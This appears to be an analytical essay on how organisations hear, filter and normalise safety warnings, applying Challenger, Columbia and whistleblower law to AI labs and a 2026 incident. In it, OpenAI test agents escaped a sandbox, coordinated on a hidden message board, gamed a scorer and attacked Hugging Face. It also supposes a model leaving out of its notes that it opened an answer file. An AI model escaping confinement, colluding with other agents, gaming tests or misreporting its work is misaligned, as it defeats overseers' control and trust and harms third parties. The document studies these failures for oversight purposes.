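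The two articles are not fully consistent. The later one argues that for many issues, particularly how people communicate, there is no objective standard for judging whether feedback is accurate. The earlier one calls the feedback inaccurately positive, which assumes one exists. This is less of a problem at a lab, because someone can compare what the chief executive heard with the original test log.

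Suppose the researcher writes "in 12 of 300 runs the notes left out that the model had opened the answer file, and we don't know why". Her manager, who has four other items to report, shortens this to "some inconsistencies between notes and logs, under investigation". The head of research then tells the chief executive that testing is on track with a few minor items open. Each version is true or nearly true, but the chief executive couldn't work out from the last one what the researcher found, and wouldn't know there was anything to ask about.

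Tourish and Robson support their argument with cases of corporate failure. They cite Dunbar and Goldberg's 1978 study of 20 firms in crisis, in which many top managers had surrounded themselves with people who agreed with them and who diluted warnings from middle managers. They also describe how Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, responded to an employee's warning by seeking legal advice on whether he could dismiss her. But all of these companies were in trouble. Successful companies may filter bad news just as heavily and have less of it, so we can't tell from the failures alone how much damage the filtering does.

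### Ethics workers at technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) covers workplaces much more like an AI lab than restaurants and hospitals are. The researchers interviewed people whose job was to bring ethical considerations into product development at technology and consulting firms. They contacted more than 150 people, and 25 agreed to talk. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and the researchers included them to learn how people outside that role saw ethics workers. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

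Open hostility was rare, and product teams generally said they were happy to help. One interviewee, Sam (all names are pseudonyms), recalled that nobody opposed the suggestions, but teams would say they had no time because they had to launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, while ethics workers usually had to ask for changes because they lacked the authority to require them. Teams often consulted them after the model had been trained, when changes were most disruptive. Gabriel, whose background was in philosophy, thought most of the resulting irritation would disappear if teams came to ethics review earlier.

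Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling, which means endorsing a concern in words while leaving the main activity unchanged. In one form, a company has a policy that staff don't follow. In the other, staff follow the policy but it does little to achieve its purpose, as when a lab runs every safety test on time but would have released the model whatever the scores were. The researchers think the second form is likely in AI ethics because its results are so hard to measure.

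Measurement was a constant problem for the interviewees. Their companies relied on a few headline metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on them. Engineers given a tool for measuring fairness would ask whether they had to score 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no answer. James, a doctoral student who had interned at a large company that made its money from user engagement, described having to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down. He didn't see anyone manage this while he was there.

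Companies also reorganised their teams often, which hurt people who relied on personal contacts. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. An ethics worker who has spent half a year learning who has influence loses most of that knowledge when the company reorganises.

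One of the four outsiders, a director the researchers call Siva, bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He said he had never needed to, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He resembles the senior managers in Tourish and Robson's fieldwork, though this comparison rests on a single interview.

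The risks of speaking up varied among staff. Sam called it risky to be loud about slowing things down. Dave left a company where he had started the ethics work because he could see himself having to blow the whistle, without protection, if a problem appeared near a launch. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

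So most of these concerns were heard, and many were believed, but they were not acted on. In other research that Ali and colleagues cite, 80 percent of surveyed algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Most participants in Ali and colleagues' own study were ethics workers, so it will lean towards their side of the story. Product managers might have described some of the same recommendations as vague, late or wrong. Because the companies are anonymous, no one can check which concerns proved justified.

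The interviewees mostly worked on fairness and similar harms, often as advisers with no formal role in the release process. A frontier lab that requires a safety team's approval before releasing a model has removed that obstacle. The other obstacles they described may remain, since the lab's safety staff also work to launch deadlines and can also be asked for a threshold that nobody knows how to set.

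### What a translated concern loses

Kate, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" at work. She learned each team's jargon and told people she was there to help them make a better product. In her experience, this worked because everyone wants better products. The objection is that staff who do this may get attention by leaving out the ethical problem that led them to raise the concern.

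Suppose the safety researcher takes Kate's approach and reports that customers won't be able to trust the model's explanations of its work. The product team agrees and trains the model to mention every file it opens, which satisfies customers. But the researcher wanted to know whether staff could catch misbehaviour by reading those explanations, and the model may have learned to mention files while still leaving out other things. The company has acted on the concern about customer trust without hearing the original one, and the next person to raise the original concern will be told that the team has already fixed it.

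Staff who translate a safety concern into business language also have to meet the standard of proof that goes with it. Once James's team had agreed to make its case in terms of money, it needed financial evidence. A researcher worried about a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't supply loss figures for it, so a manager who has been told to think of safety as product quality can reasonably ask why this defect should outrank others that customers have noticed.

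Sonenshein accepts part of this. He told Conner that organisations may fail to recognise their real reasons for acting, and that people may feel anxious about saying one thing in public while believing another. On the whole he admires those who do it anyway, because raising social issues inside a business takes courage. A defender of translation could add that a perfectly worded warning does nothing if nobody reads it. They could also argue that customers and safety researchers often want the same problem fixed, such as a model sometimes deleting the wrong files, and that it then hardly matters whose concern prompts the fix.

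The researcher can also reframe only the opening of her report. She could start with the effect on customers and then state what would resolve the issue, such as a separate monitor catching the omissions in a fresh set of tests. The team then couldn't close the issue just by satisfying customers. If Mayer and colleagues are right, staff at a company with safety in its mission may have less need to reframe their concerns than they suppose.

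These replies work as long as some version of the product would satisfy everyone. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees brought up a case where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is hard to present as a way to improve the feature. A safety researcher who thinks a model shouldn't be released has the same problem. She can use business language to ask for better monitoring or more tests, but when she wants the company to stop the release, she will probably have to say so in her own terms and face whatever consequences Burris's challengers faced.

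### Formal channels and the law

Staff who can't persuade their managers, or are afraid to try, can now use channels that depend less on how persuasive they are. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in January 2026, covers AI safety as well as breaches of law or company rules, and it prohibits retaliation. Employees can go to their manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal teams. Since April 2024 they have also been able to report anonymously to a 24-hour hotline. OpenAI acknowledges their right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets outside such protected disclosures.

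According to OpenAI, its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and may share certain issues with the board's audit committee. Those teams are suited to investigating a broken rule, but a log that five colleagues read in five different ways isn't evidence that anyone broke one. OpenAI names no research team in its announcement that would work out what such a log means.

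California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, goes further in one respect. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented example, that would include the head of monitoring and probably the safety researchers, but it is unclear whether it would include the engineer who maintains the testing software. The threshold is also high, because a catastrophic risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A report about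 twelve incomplete sets of notes would be unlikely to meet that threshold without much more argument.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, and show reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026, its protections have also covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive applies to breaches of the law, so it is less help to someone whose company is doing something dangerous but lawful.

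These rules affect two of the steps in uptake, because a company that follows them has to let the concern be heard and send some kind of answer. No law can make an executive believe a report, and a company might meet a deadline by replying "we have looked into this and consider it closed", which gives the reporter nothing to argue with. The quarterly report to directors could matter more, because directors can then learn of a concern without relying on managers to summarise it.

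Little is known about how much staff use any of this. OpenAI's announcement contains no figures for its anonymous line. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of lab employees' reports every year from 2027. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI workers, is surveying employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions, which it developed with Coventry University, cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report.

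The survey is meant to measure employees' caution, which may also keep them from answering it. Respondents needn't name their employer, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device on a private network. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the form, to weed out impostors. A nervous employee may well notice the inconsistency. People with a grievance are also more likely to spend fifteen minutes on the form, while somebody who dismissed a strange output will have nothing to report.

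## How warning signs come to seem normal

In the invented example of the model that opened an answer file, the product manager could link to an old ticket about an earlier model. That model's notes hadn't matched its behaviour either, and nothing bad had come of it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how a whole organisation can come to reason like this. She studied why NASA launched a space shuttle in 1986 despite years of damage to the seals in shuttle booster rockets. She called the process normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to accept warning signs as ordinary because earlier ones did no visible harm.

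Researchers now apply Vaughan's idea to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count Challenger among the disasters whose lessons the AI industry hasn't learned. They argue that such disasters are rarely freak accidents, because people usually knew about the hazard beforehand. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some OpenAI staff had noticed the agents behaving oddly in the weeks before, so the attack is a good test of whether the idea explains much at a frontier lab.

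### Five years of damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas wasn't supposed to reach either ring, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into one of the primary rings.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the work, took the erosion seriously. They looked for the cause and tested how much damage a ring could withstand. They cut away more rubber than the gas had eroded, and the ring still sealed, which gave them a safety margin. When erosion came back on several flights in 1984, it stayed within that margin, so they judged it acceptable.

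Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence in the records. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and returned safely, and that flight became part of the evidence at the next review.

The damage got worse in 1985. After the coldest launch to date, in January, inspectors found that gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints. Thiokol told NASA that cold probably made this more likely but that the risk was still acceptable. On a flight in April, gas burned through a primary ring in a different joint and damaged the backup behind it. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until somebody had dealt with the problem, but the manager of the booster project waived it before every later launch.

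In 1981 any damage was a departure from the design, but by 1985 the engineers expected damage and argued about how much. The case is disturbing because they had a test or a calculation behind most of these steps, which made the problem harder to spot than it would have been in a careless organisation.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference about the next morning's launch. The forecast for Florida was far below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F, their temperature at the coldest previous launch.

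The managers at Marshall attacked the reasoning, asking how cold could be the cause when Thiokol's own charts showed gas getting past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The engineers believed that cold stiffened the rubber and slowed the seal, but they couldn't calculate by how much. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the rings from the cold flight, had seen much blacker soot in those joints than in joints from warm flights. The managers treated this as an observation and required numbers to support a recommendation to stop a launch.

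Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly, but Boisjoly later testified that this time the engineers had to prove it wasn't. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

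The engineers had better evidence than they presented. When they looked for a link between temperature and ring damage, they concentrated on flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 launches with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four of the colder launches.

Vaughan expected to find managers who broke the rules to keep to a schedule, but they had almost always followed the rules, including those for granting waivers. Vaughan thought schedule pressure mattered a great deal because everyone at NASA had come to see it as a normal part of engineering, not because it led anyone to gamble knowingly with the crew's lives. The way NASA divided up its work also kept information from people who needed it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. For example, the top officials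 responsible for the launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

Boisjoly judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. He had been in the room, and six months earlier he had warned his superiors in writing that the seals could kill a crew. The two views are partly compatible, since a person can sincerely believe a risk is acceptable and still be at fault for not checking.

### The foam strike on Columbia

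On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the shuttle's original requirements did not allow any debris to hit it. But foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The crews had returned safely every time, and NASA had come to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem to repair between flights.

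The engineers who assessed this strike while Columbia was in orbit used a computer model based on tests with pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller. It predicted that the damage could go right through the wing's protective tiles, but they discounted the result because they knew the model tended to overestimate damage. They also asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers wanted to know whether anyone had a mandatory need for the pictures, and dropped the request when they couldn't identify one. To demonstrate the need, the engineers would have had to show that the wing had a serious hole in it, and they wanted the pictures to find out whether it did.

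Roger Dunbar and Raghu Garud argued in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* (2009) that NASA's knowledge of the foam was spread across groups with different standards of evidence, so they never settled what the foam strike meant. Mission managers compared it with past flights and with NASA's categories, which treated foam as a maintenance matter. The engineers compared it with their test data, which didn't cover anything so large, and saw a reason to find out more. On this account, both groups were behaving sensibly by their own standards, not simply becoming complacent. Because the flight continued while they disagreed, the managers' reading prevailed by default.

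The two shuttle cases differ in how the warning failed. Challenger's engineers got a long hearing, and the people who overruled them gave reasons, which is closer to a reasoned rejection than to a dismissal, even if those reasons put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Columbia's managers dismissed the warning when they called off the search for pictures without finding out why the engineers wanted them. This didn't require ill will, because the managers thought they already knew what foam did to the shuttle.

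Good faith is harder to establish than it looks, though. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that people who run complex systems make the best judgements they can with the information they have. That assumption has the same weakness as Snook's approach to the helicopter shootdown. At NASA, treating a foam strike as a safety problem would also have delayed later flights.

### What OpenAI staff saw before the attack

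The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing several models, with their usual safeguards off, on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can hack. The agents were supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

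Two of these investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onwards. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its response, so nearly everything public about the earlier signs comes from OpenAI's technical report on the attack and its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table follows these two accounts.

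| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages | Nobody that OpenAI mentions | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents used the notes as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw one agent using the board and some of the internet access | OpenAI doesn't say |
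| 27 June | A monitoring tool picked up agents probing the research network | On-call responders | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The software store crashed, and an investigation found that an intruder had taken control of it | Incident responders | Took the store offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board, got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing until an alert on 19 July |

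The late-May sighting is the hardest to judge because OpenAI doesn't identify the team, or say what it made of the agent's behaviour or whom it told. The team may have raised the alarm without result, or it may have taken the behaviour for more cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem found in every current frontier model. Someone who sees reward hacking every week could easily mistake a note asking for a missing file for another case of it. That would be normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense, but there's no public evidence that it happened.

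The alert of 27 June is the closest parallel to the O-rings. The responders worked out that the agents were using the software store as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network, yet the on-call staff advised letting the test run. Perhaps the name of the test reassured them, since agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to probe things. But these agents were probing OpenAI's own network rather than the targets in their tasks, so knowing which test the activity came from didn't make it safe. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they weighed the danger and judged it small or stopped asking questions once they had found the source.

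Staff responded to the crash in early July by taking the store offline, cancelling the agents' credentials and telling the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. They appear to have treated the episode as a security hole, a problem with a known type of solution. But the agents would look for another hole as soon as the tests resumed, and they were back on the internet by 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at that point about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May.

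The comparison with the O-rings fails here. The booster engineers knew about the earlier damage, and each safe flight gave them another precedent for accepting the next. OpenAI's leaders hadn't heard of the earlier incidents, so those precedents couldn't have reassured them. They lacked the history that would have made the July crash alarming, which is much more like structural secrecy. NASA also spent more than four years getting used to damaged rings, while only about six weeks passed between the first sighting at OpenAI and the attack.

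### Missed, or seen and explained away

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Of these two failures, only failing to act can be a failure of sensemaking. People who fail to act on a sign have seen it and may have talked themselves out of worrying, whereas people who miss a sign may never have had it in front of them.

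During the attack itself, the problem was mostly that nobody was looking. OpenAI had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. So no one at OpenAI had the evidence to misread from 8 to 13 July, while agents were posting tens of thousands of messages and files.

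A sensemaking researcher could reply that someone chose where to put the monitors. Staff who trusted the sandbox had little reason to watch it closely, so they wouldn't learn that it leaked, which is enactment in Weick's sense. But a wish to save computing power would also explain the choice, and OpenAI hasn't said which reason mattered.

So the research only partly fits these events. In the decision of 27 June, people seem to have seen a warning sign and explained it away. The repairs of early July look like a real response, but one based on too narrow a reading of the problem. The May sighting is open to almost any interpretation, and nobody saw the attack itself.

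Better monitoring alone might not have been enough. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the tool also alerted people on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it changed what happens after an alert. For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, since anyone who wants to keep an experiment running has to show that the alarm is mistaken. But if staff get used to a certain kind of alert turning out to be harmless, they may come to accept "we've seen this before" as proof of a false alarm. NASA's launch constraint also put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly, until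 the waivers became routine.

The OpenAI accounts differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should" have.

### What the lawsuits allege

A public interest law nonprofit has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California also sued in November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

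The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. The phrase "ignored or missed" again doesn't specify which happened. But the attorney general blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that's right, OpenAI's staff may have understood the signs and carried on because stopping would have slowed growth and development. OpenAI's published timeline can't rule this out, because it records what people did but very little of what they thought.

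In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes OpenAI as replying that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. That doesn't answer the charge about the earlier signs, because staff should be quicker to recognise a problem that every lab knows about.

The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but the title of a personal post by one of the outside investigators, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggests otherwise. The surprise of someone who studies these risks professionally is decent evidence that the attack wasn't obvious to the field. It's weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose staff had evidence from the sightings of May and June. It may have been easy to foresee that agents would get out of the sandbox again, but much harder to foresee that hundreds of them would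 organise an attack on another company.

### Reading the signs backwards

The responder who looked at the alert on 27 June didn't know how events would end, as readers of the table do. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how hindsight bias leads accident investigators to dwell on what an operator did wrong instead of asking what it made sense to do at the time. To judge the responder fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts came in that month and how many were false alarms. Letting the test run looks careless if there were three similar alerts, but if there were 3,000, this one may not have stood out.

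OpenAI's statement about its monitors has the same weakness. For its reviews of past runs, the company used what it had learned from the attack to tune its monitors to spot this sort of behaviour, and monitors tuned on an incident will do well at catching it. It would be more useful to know how often they would have raised false alarms on ordinary runs, since staff who get many false alarms will learn to discount them.

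Another problem is that researchers choose which cases to study by how they turned out. Suppose that people get used to small warning signs in 900 of 1,000 projects, and that 1 percent of projects end in disaster whether or not this happens. Nine of the ten disasters will come from projects where people got used to the warnings. Someone who studied only the disasters would find this pattern in nearly all of them and might well conclude that it was the cause, even though it made no difference in this example.

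The engineers at the Challenger teleconference made much the same mistake. They looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings and couldn't see a clear link with temperature without the undamaged flights for comparison. Their selection hid a real cause, whereas the selection in the example creates a false one.

Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch is better protected against hindsight than most, because it uses documents to trace what people knew on each date and covers the earlier launch decisions as well as the fatal one. Much the same reasoning about the O-rings came before a long run of flights that returned safely, so the theory on its own can't tell us which launch would fail. It does explain how people who were paying attention came to accept a risk they would have refused at the outset.

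Public evidence from AI labs is probably even more lopsided. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Many of those fixes must have started with somebody noticing something odd and a colleague taking it seriously, but these episodes are seldom named or dated, whereas the attack on Hugging Face got a 38-page report. The closest thing to a wider count is in a complaint by California's Attorney General, which alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if accurate, that figure covers only failures, so we can't learn from it how many warnings staff acted on in time, or how many of the failures were preceded by any warning.

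The people who supply the evidence also have reasons to be cautious in how they present it. Outside lawyers played a large part in the investigation behind OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions with OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. Outside investigators who depend on being invited back will tend to feel pressure to soften their reports even when nobody asks them to.

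A lab could get much better evidence from its own records. It could take every alert and staff report from, say, March to August, remove anything that reveals what happened next, and ask reviewers from outside the teams involved to rate how worrying each one looked. It could then compare the ratings with what staff did at the time. If the alert of 27 June ranked near the top, the responders probably explained away something that should have worried them. If it ranked near the middle, the fault would lie more with what the company chose to monitor and what it passed on to the people on call.

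## Power over whose account prevails

Columbia's managers got their way by default. In other disputes, each side tries to get colleagues to accept its account, and one side may be able to fire the other. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and the three replied that OpenAI had punished them for their safety work. Their former colleagues, who had seen little of the evidence and were paid by OpenAI, had to decide whom to believe.

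### What sensemaking research left out

Sensemaking researchers have paid more attention to whether people find an account convincing than to who wanted them to be convinced. Schildt, Mantere and Cornelissen (2020) argue in *Power in Sensemaking Processes* that this is because researchers concentrated on the accounts people ended up with rather than on how they reached them, and left people's interests and long-term goals in the background. This omission is odd, because an event surprising enough to need explaining may also threaten whoever is in charge, such as the person who approved a test from which agents escaped.

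Their own argument starts from the claim that an account seems plausible when it fits what people have seen and already believe. People can nearly always find something that contradicts an account if they look for it, and they can nearly always make the account fit by ignoring what they find. Whether an account seems plausible therefore depends a lot on when people stop looking, which others can influence. For example, a manager who wants a team to treat an odd log as a known issue may be able to get that result without arguing for it, by moving the meeting on to the next item.

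Schildt and colleagues distinguish episodic from systemic power. Episodic power is a deliberate attempt to coerce, influence or manipulate someone, such as a chief executive telling the safety team to stop using the word "deception". Systemic power works through people's identities and the ideas they take for granted, without anyone having to exercise it. It would have the same effect as the chief executive's order if the team's members never considered the word "deception" because they thought serious engineers didn't talk like that.

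Systemic power can also be useful. A teacher's authority gets students to do as they are told, which helps them learn. Similarly, shared rules about what makes a test valid save a lab's researchers from arguing about every result.

Systemic power is very hard to test for, because a researcher can attribute staff's acceptance of their leaders' account to ideas they have absorbed, and their rejection of it to resistance. One possible check would be to show the same log to new recruits and long-serving staff. If the long-serving staff worry less, they may have absorbed the company's view of such logs, or they may just know more about them.

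### Four ways to read the same log

People vary in how consciously they think about an event and in how committed they are to their first reading of it. Schildt and colleagues combine these two differences into four types of sensemaking. "Algorithmic" here means reasoning through a ready-made script, and has nothing to do with computers. The examples in the table use the invented log and its 12 odd runs again.

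| Type | How people think | Example with the log | Sensegiving that encourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Without much thought, committed to the first reading | A product manager sees a familiar pattern and closes the thread | Suppressive |
| Algorithmic | Consciously, but committed to the first reading | A test designer writes two careful pages on why faulty tests don't count | Authoritative |
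| Improvisational | Without much thought, ready to change course | An engineer moves the file, reruns the test and follows up whatever looks odd | Inspirational |
| Reflective | Consciously, with several readings in play | The head of monitoring lists three explanations and asks what would tell them apart | Expansive |

The test designer's two pages and Thiokol's years of O-ring reviews both show why careful reasoning isn't the same as an open mind. Automatic sensemaking isn't always bad, either. Experienced fire commanders often act on the one plan they remember without comparing it to others, and this works well where conditions are stable enough for experience to be a good guide. Staff at a frontier lab have less reason to trust their first impressions, since the models they learned from may be a year out of date.

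Schildt and colleagues also describe what moves people from one type to another. People commit to an account sooner when a familiar explanation or a strong identity covers the situation, when they are dealing with superiors, and when a meeting or a plan requires a conclusion. A superior's presence alone can have this effect. Before two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife in 1977, one co-pilot suppressed his doubts about taking off. His captain had given him his qualification check two months earlier.

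Deadlines can do the same. The leaders of one university merger made it seem urgent and inevitable, so staff spent their time planning how to merge instead of asking whether they should. A lab's weekly "launch readiness" meeting may have a similar effect on its safety team, who can raise problems to fix before the launch but will find it awkward to ask whether to launch at all.

People stay more doubtful when they can draw on several bodies of knowledge and when they talk to their peers. Schildt and colleagues think that doubt spreads among peers more easily than certainty. They cite research on managers of national subsidiaries who talked to one another without involving headquarters and arrived at an understanding of their situation that worked well and was very critical of their superiors.

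People think less consciously when a situation is familiar or they are in a hurry, and more consciously when they face competing demands or have to justify themselves. The pressure to justify may be strongest when it comes from outsiders, because superiors often care more about compliance than about the quality of reasoning. This is a good argument for outside evaluators even when they find nothing new, because staff who expect to be asked why they let a test continue have a reason to work out an answer beforehand. However, staff might just get better at defending what they had already decided, which would make their thinking algorithmic, not reflective.

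All of this is theory, built by reinterpreting other people's case studies, and we can learn little from it about how strong each influence is. When a deadline pushes a team to commit and a coming audit pushes it to think harder, we can't predict from the four types which will have more effect.

### Closing a question or opening it

The kinds of sensegiving in the table differ in whether they settle a question or open it to other answers. Suppressive sensegiving imposes one interpretation so quickly that nobody considers another. Authoritative sensegiving offers a complete account, with a goal and a clear way to reach it. Inspirational sensegiving gives people new ideas to try, and expansive sensegiving gives them competing ideas to reason about. A head of research could open the question of the log by asking each of her colleagues to write the strongest argument against their own explanation.

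Sensegiving often comes with sensebreaking, the attempt to invalidate an understanding that others already hold. Michael Pratt developed the idea in a 2000 study of distributors for Amway, a direct-selling company. The distributors encouraged recruits to feel dissatisfied with themselves by comparing who they were with who they might become, then offered the company's ideals to fill the gap. Schildt and colleagues extend the term beyond identity to include discrediting an awkward observation and questioning a comfortable account before everyone settles on it.

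A person can also deal with a rival account by hiding it. Eero Vaara and Philippe Monin called this "sensehiding" in a 2010 study of how managers justified a merger. A manager who leaves a rival account off the agenda doesn't have to refute it, and the people at the meeting may never learn that it existed.

Whether it is good to silence doubt depends largely on whether the person doing so is right, and the type of sensegiving is not evidence of that. In 2005 London police shot dead an innocent man, Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Officers had repeated and reinforced that understanding until they dismissed signs against it, including that he had stopped to pick up a newspaper. In contrast, when a wildfire overtook a crew at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949, their leader lit a patch of grass and told them to join him in the burnt area instead of running. Schildt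 and colleagues count this as suppressive sensegiving that failed, but the leader survived and most of the men who ran died.

### Contests between frames

People other than leaders also compete over whose account prevails. Sarah Kaplan's *Framing Contests* (2008) follows managers and technical staff at a communications technology company after the telecoms boom collapsed. They disagreed about where the market was going and therefore about which projects to fund. They couldn't settle this by looking at the facts, because the market they were arguing about didn't exist yet.

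Kaplan watched people try to get the company to act on their own frame. They tried to establish the frame's legitimacy, for example by showing that it fitted the evidence and the company's goals. They also tried to establish their own legitimacy, so that colleagues would accept them as the right people to judge. Against opponents, they argued that a rival frame rested on poor evidence or that its supporters weren't qualified to have a view. Some tried to win opponents over by broadening a frame to include what those opponents cared about. When no frame won, the company tended to postpone the decision.

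Kaplan found that framing helped to determine who had power, rather than only justifying what powerful people had already decided. When the market was unclear, people with little authority could win over higher-ranking colleagues by arguing skillfully. However, the study covers only one company, and skill is a weak explanation for winning when the main evidence of skill is winning. People who lost a framing contest there also usually lost a project's funding, not their jobs.

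### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the attack. Balesni had also been working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

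People already felt strongly about outside scrutiny of OpenAI when news of the firings broke on 1 October. On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about concerns over how well anyone could monitor the company's Astra model. On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside evaluators wider access to the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes the company's first explanation, that the three people fired had mishandled information outside its procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work".

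A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight and advisory bodies. They deny being the source for *The Information* and maintain that they worked within the company's norms at the time. They describe the investigation of the attack as unprecedented and say OpenAI was writing its policies while the work was going on. They also say Balesni kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

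Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked IT to remove the access once she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

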